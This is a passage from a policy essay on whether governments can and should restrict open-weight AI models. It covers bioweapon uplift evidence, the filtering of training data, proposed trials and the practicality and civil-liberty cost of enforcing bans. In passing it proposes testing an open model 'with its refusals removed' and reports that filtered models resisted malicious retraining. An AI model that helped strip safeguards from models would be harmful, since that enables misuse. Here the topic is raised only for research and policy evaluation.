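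This result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 chatbots, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Models are also much better now. The trial tested beginners, and someone with some training who gets stuck on one step may be a more frightening attacker.

Some evidence suggests that leaving dangerous material out of the training data would reduce the danger. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained without material useful for biological weapons. These models withstood more than ten times as much retraining by would-be attackers as models with other safeguards, and did about as well on unrelated tests. They could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, so the method protects less well against a person who has already found that information.

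The models in that study had 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. A bigger model may be able to infer the omitted knowledge from ordinary biology. If the method works at that size, developers could publish weights that lack this knowledge but are useful for nearly everything else, and much of the biological case for restriction would no longer apply. Medical researchers who need the knowledge would then have to use a closed model or train an open one on it.

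Biology differs most from hacking in defence, because nobody can get a vaccine to every person overnight, the way Mozilla can send a repair to every copy of Firefox. The best case on record was still faster than the years that Amodei expects. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. But much of the world waited another year or more for doses, and millions of people died in the meantime.

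A six-month head start is therefore less useful in biology. Defenders with a better model can't develop a vaccine against a weapon that nobody has made yet. They can prepare in general ways, such as stockpiling masks, testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses and improving ventilation, but those measures take years to put in place.

Open models also help people defending against biological threats, especially in countries whose scientists can't get or afford the best closed models. But a laboratory designing vaccines is easier to identify and vouch for than an anonymous programmer repairing software, so limiting closed models to approved users would exclude fewer defenders in biology than in computer security.

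The evidence that open weights add much danger is weaker in biology than in hacking, but the consequences of being wrong about biology are far worse. People who care most about the most likely harm will focus on ransomware attacks on hospitals, while those who care most about the largest possible harm will worry about a pandemic, even at low odds. More data on either threat would not settle that disagreement, because it is partly about how much risk of catastrophe a free society should accept.

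### What results would change the estimate

Much of the remaining disagreement is factual, and better tests could narrow it. For hacking, researchers could randomly assign moderately skilled teams to use an altered open model, a publicly available closed model or ordinary tools, then have them attack realistic networks with defenders present. If the teams with the open model broke into many more networks than the others, civil libertarians would find it hard to keep calling the harm from open weights speculative. If they did no better than the teams with the closed model, safety advocates would have to accept that closing the weights would protect very little.

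Losses from real crime would also be useful evidence, though they would take longer to appear. The case for restrictions would be stronger if attacks on organisations that update promptly rose sharply in the months after each strong open release, and police kept finding downloaded models on seized machines. If losses stayed flat through 2027, while investigators got better at recovering attackers' tools and rarely found an open model among them, Lambert's point would be much better supported than it was after one month.

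The obvious next step in biology is to repeat the novice trial using a current open model with its refusals removed, again with harmless tasks, and to add a group with some laboratory training. A large improvement in either group would be the strongest evidence yet for holding back some weights. A second null result, from a trial large enough to detect a modest benefit, would weaken the forecast that the biological case for restriction depends on. If a filtered model the size of Kimi K3 still lacked dangerous biological knowledge after determined retraining, that would partly satisfy both sides.

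People on each side could say now which of these results they would accept. A civil libertarian who asks the government to prove the danger should be able to say what proof, short of an actual attack, would be enough. A safety advocate who thinks a month without reported harm means little, because nobody can see what people do with downloaded models, should say how many years without it would count as evidence.

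## Whether restrictions can be enforced and at what cost to liberty

Even if better tests showed that open weights were very dangerous, a restriction would be worthwhile only if the government could enforce it. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend largely on whether the ban applies to the developer, the site that hosts the files, the company that supplies the computers, or the person who has a copy.

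### Developers before release

Only a rule for developers can take effect while the weights are still secret. Such a rule could stop a release completely, and officials would have to watch only the few companies that can afford to train a leading model. They could check test results without inspecting anyone's computer.

Such a rule would miss foreign developers, weights that a thief or an employee leaks, and most of the people who alter models that are already public. Hugging Face alone holds more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China.

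Restricting open model weights could limit the freedom to publish and do research. David Sacks predicts that an AI regulator, which he calls a "DMV" after the offices that issue American driving licences, would create long queues of models waiting for approval (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). A deadline for officials to decide would help reduce these delays.

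Under export controls, developers allowed to supply Americans but not foreigners would also have to check who is downloading their models. An essay in Just Security warns that these identity checks would destroy "the core of open access" while doing little about misuse within the United States. The checks would end anonymous downloading for everyone, and a single approved user could still repost the file.

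### Download sites

An order to remove a model from Hugging Face would stop casual users and most companies, which don't want files from strangers, but not anyone determined to get it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that copies are also on other sites and circulate as torrents, which let users share pieces of a file directly with one another. Running the largest models is expensive, but storing one is cheap, because a compressed copy of Kimi K3 fits on a two-terabyte drive.

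A site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by calculating a short code from its contents. But changing a single weight changes the code, and companies routinely compress models, fine-tune them or distil them into others. After enough of these changes, Tom's Hardware notes, it is hard to say whether a model is Chinese or American. A site that faced penalties for mistakes would probably remove anything doubtful, including lawful models. The Supreme Court had a similar fear about booksellers in 1959.

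Foreign sites would still offer the weights. The government could order internet providers to block those sites, but people can get around the blocks with a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another country. To make the blocks work, officials would also have to restrict VPNs, which protect ordinary privacy too.

### How much hardware a model needs

A model's weights have to fit in a computer's fast memory for it to run at a useful speed. Engineers often shrink a model by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight or sixteen, which usually lowers its quality slightly. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters.

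| Model | Parameters | Memory at four bits each | What could hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | Five such chips |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A well-equipped laptop |
| A typical small model | 4 billion | 2 GB | Almost any recent laptop |

These figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. A user who accepts very slow answers can keep part of a large model on a disk. But Webster (2026) says in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

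### Cloud companies and chips

Few individuals can run Kimi K3 themselves, so a rule for the companies that host it could take it away from most Americans. Such a rule could also catch some criminals, since a cloud company can check a customer's identity, keep payment records and close the account. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang (2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*) that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security with them. But attackers can rent that power, and each of Epoch AI's successful attacks on Firefox used only about $1,000 of it.

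A rule for cloud companies would not cover small models, foreign hosts or organisations with their own machines. A company that owns enough chips can run a banned model in a data centre with no internet connection, and regulators would struggle to detect it. Pressure on American hosts can also backfire. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that frightening the biggest cloud companies away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". Those providers might take less care with customers' data and be less willing to help the police.

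How much a restriction intrudes on privacy depends on what the host has to check. Banning the host from offering Kimi K3 as a service would deprive customers of a product but reveal nothing new about them. To stop customers from loading Kimi K3 onto machines they rent, the host would have to inspect what they run, which could expose a newspaper's documents or a hospital's records. The host might also have to stop offering enclaves, the sealed hardware that keeps prompts private. A milder rule would require hosts to identify anyone who rents a very large number of chips, without inspecting their work. This would affect few people but miss attackers who need only a few chips.

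Governments can also restrict chips. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, names chips, advanced memory and the networks that link them as chokepoints for slowing China's AI (FDD, 2025). Refusing to sell chips to a Chinese company doesn't stop any American from publishing or reading anything, so civil libertarians have little reason to object. But export controls mainly make future models harder to train, and they don't affect an American who already owns chips. Restricting how that person uses them would mean registering or limiting private computers, which right-to-compute laws are meant to prevent.

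### People who have a copy

A four-billion-parameter model takes up about as much space as a film and runs without the internet, so no host or cloud company is involved. To stop people from using one at home, the government would have to act against them directly.

The government could make possession of the weights a crime. This would frighten law-abiding people into deleting their copies and give prosecutors an extra charge against a hacker caught with an altered model, but it would miss nearly everyone who kept quiet. To find them, the government could make internet providers inspect downloads, or make laptop manufacturers install software that searches the owner's files. Encryption would defeat the inspection of downloads, so officials would soon want a way around it, which would revive the 1990s dispute over encryption. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant, based on probable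 cause, to search a home or the computers in it, and someone quietly running a model gives the police little reason to suspect anything.

American law forbids possessing one kind of file, sexual abuse images of children, and the Supreme Court upheld such a ban in 1990. Online services find many of these images by comparing uploads with known examples. That method would work badly for models, which people can alter easily and never need to upload. The police would therefore find banned models mostly on devices they had seized for other reasons. If millions of people broke the law but the police enforced it only against those already under suspicion, it would be easy to use against a journalist or a protest organiser.

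### Lawful firms and attackers

Many opponents of restriction argue that a US ban would bind law-abiding companies but not attackers. Stout calls for abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims and have serious unintended consequences. Some safety advocates are also skeptical of bans. Amodei writes in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that he doesn't regard them as "a useful measure".

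The argument is persuasive against a ban on using Chinese models. A bank in Ohio would obey the ban and lose a tool that could help investigate a break-in, while a ransomware gang abroad would keep using the models. The argument is weaker against rules for hosts, because some attackers use hosted copies for convenience. Malware that Ukraine reported in 2025, for example, reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers. But cutting off attackers might push them towards private copies that leave no logs. The argument is weakest against a rule that stops a release, since an attacker can't download a model that its developer never published. Amodei can therefore reject a ban and still want mandatory testing.

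The government may also be able to drive Chinese models out of American companies without banning them. The Decoder reports that a source close to the administration described "slower and more durable" measures to Axios, including purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies. Ball had similarly predicted that officials would create just enough legal risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off". This approach requires little enforcement because companies police themselves, but like a ban, it works only on companies that care what regulators think.

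Informal pressure is also harder to challenge in court. A company can sue over a formal order, but if it drops Qwen because an official hinted at trouble, it has no order to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Anyone relying on that ruling would have to prove that the hint amounted to coercion, and probably also that the First Amendment covers publishing or using the model.

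### China's divided policy

American rules cannot reach the Chinese laboratories that publish most of the best open models, but the Chinese government can regulate them. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks the government has embraced open models without deciding how to balance openness against control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that countries must "encourage open source and openness", which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. He also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

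China gains a lot from open releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and talent to its start-ups, and undercut expensive American models. They also suit laboratories that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves because of American export controls. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese banks, ministries and the army can run open models offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

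Webster infers that the Chinese government did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because it could have stopped their release. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, since identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China. It might reconsider after a cyberattack that endangered Chinese systems, or a demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen. Even then, officials could require safeguards instead of forbidding releases. They may also believe they have time, because American laboratories are ahead and will probably meet new dangers first.

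Two months after Webster wrote, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft of 16 October would prohibit exports of technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would cover restricted technology sent abroad to run on machines there, but not foreigners' use of a model on Chinese servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public would be exempt and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

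The promise of simplified licensing implies that some future open releases would need a licence. The think tank CNAS (2026) introduced its October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by saying the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights. That shift is not yet certain, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared, and the public consultation ended only on 15 November. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts that China will keep some models open and close others. That would fit a proposal from the law professor Chen Bing, described by Cheung and Wang, under which developers would register basic open models, submit leading ones to a security assessment and generally keep the most sensitive ones closed.

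If the draft becomes law, it could do more to limit the supply of dangerous open weights than anything Washington has proposed. It would also reduce foreign users' privacy. A start-up in Nairobi that could no longer download the best Chinese model could still use it by sending prompts to a server in China.

### Whether other countries would join

Many governments rely on open weights in their own AI plans. Singapore, for example, has used Qwen as the base for a national model. An index described in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. A general ban on open weights would therefore disrupt more than half of those 40 projects.

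Dependence on Chinese models worries some of these countries' advisers too. An essay in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some leverage over its own network. But such dependence is a reason to want more suppliers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) therefore urges the United States to develop safer open models rather than lose the field to China.

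A narrow agreement on the most dangerous models is more plausible. On 23 July, while officials in Washington were discussing bans, the United States, China and 19 other Asia-Pacific economies endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance" (The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026)). That phrase is too vague to commit any of them to specific measures. A more useful step came in September, when the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. Sacks had argued in August that China would not adopt the constraints that Amodei wanted for American developers. The October draft makes Sacks's claim less certain, but controlling exports is not the same as testing every model, and neither government has agreed to let the other check its laboratories.

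### Imperfect rules and the lightest control

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a rule some people evade is still useful if it slows the spread of a dangerous ability while defenders repair their software. FDD says good export controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to build leading AI, though its argument concerns chips and know-how, not published weights. According to another Just Security essay, controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once open releases have spread innovation around the world.

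How long a rule delays access to a capability depends on how soon somebody outside its reach publishes an equally capable model. By Raschka's measure, on 3 December the best American open model was 84 days further behind the leading closed models than the best Chinese open model was. An American rule that blocked Amazon's Ergo would therefore have caused almost no delay, because people could already download a better model. If China alone had blocked Kimi K3.1 Pro, an equally good American open model might have taken about 84 days to appear. A joint rule could delay access for longer, until a developer in a third country caught up or somebody leaked the weights. The prospect of delay is therefore a good reason for the United States to seek an agreement with China, but it does little to justify acting alone unless an American company is about to publish a model well ahead of every other open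 one.

Supporters can also argue that controls on developers intrude least on private life. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness for models whose developers have rigorously assessed the risks and demonstrated safety. Such a rule would apply to a few large organisations with lawyers, and it could be enforced without searching homes or reading prompts. The paper found no commonly adopted standard for these release decisions in the EU, the United States, China or the United Kingdom.

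Civil libertarians can accept this comparison and still object, because a permit rule for developers is a prior restraint and refusing a permit deprives everyone else of the model. They also have reason to worry that once a forbidden model appears on a foreign site, officials will want powers over download sites, then cloud companies, and eventually people with copies. Congress could limit those powers in the same law, for example by protecting private possession and forbidding hosts to inspect customers' work. Safety advocates who say they want to regulate only developers could support those limits, though they would have to accept that officials could not reach some dangerous copies.
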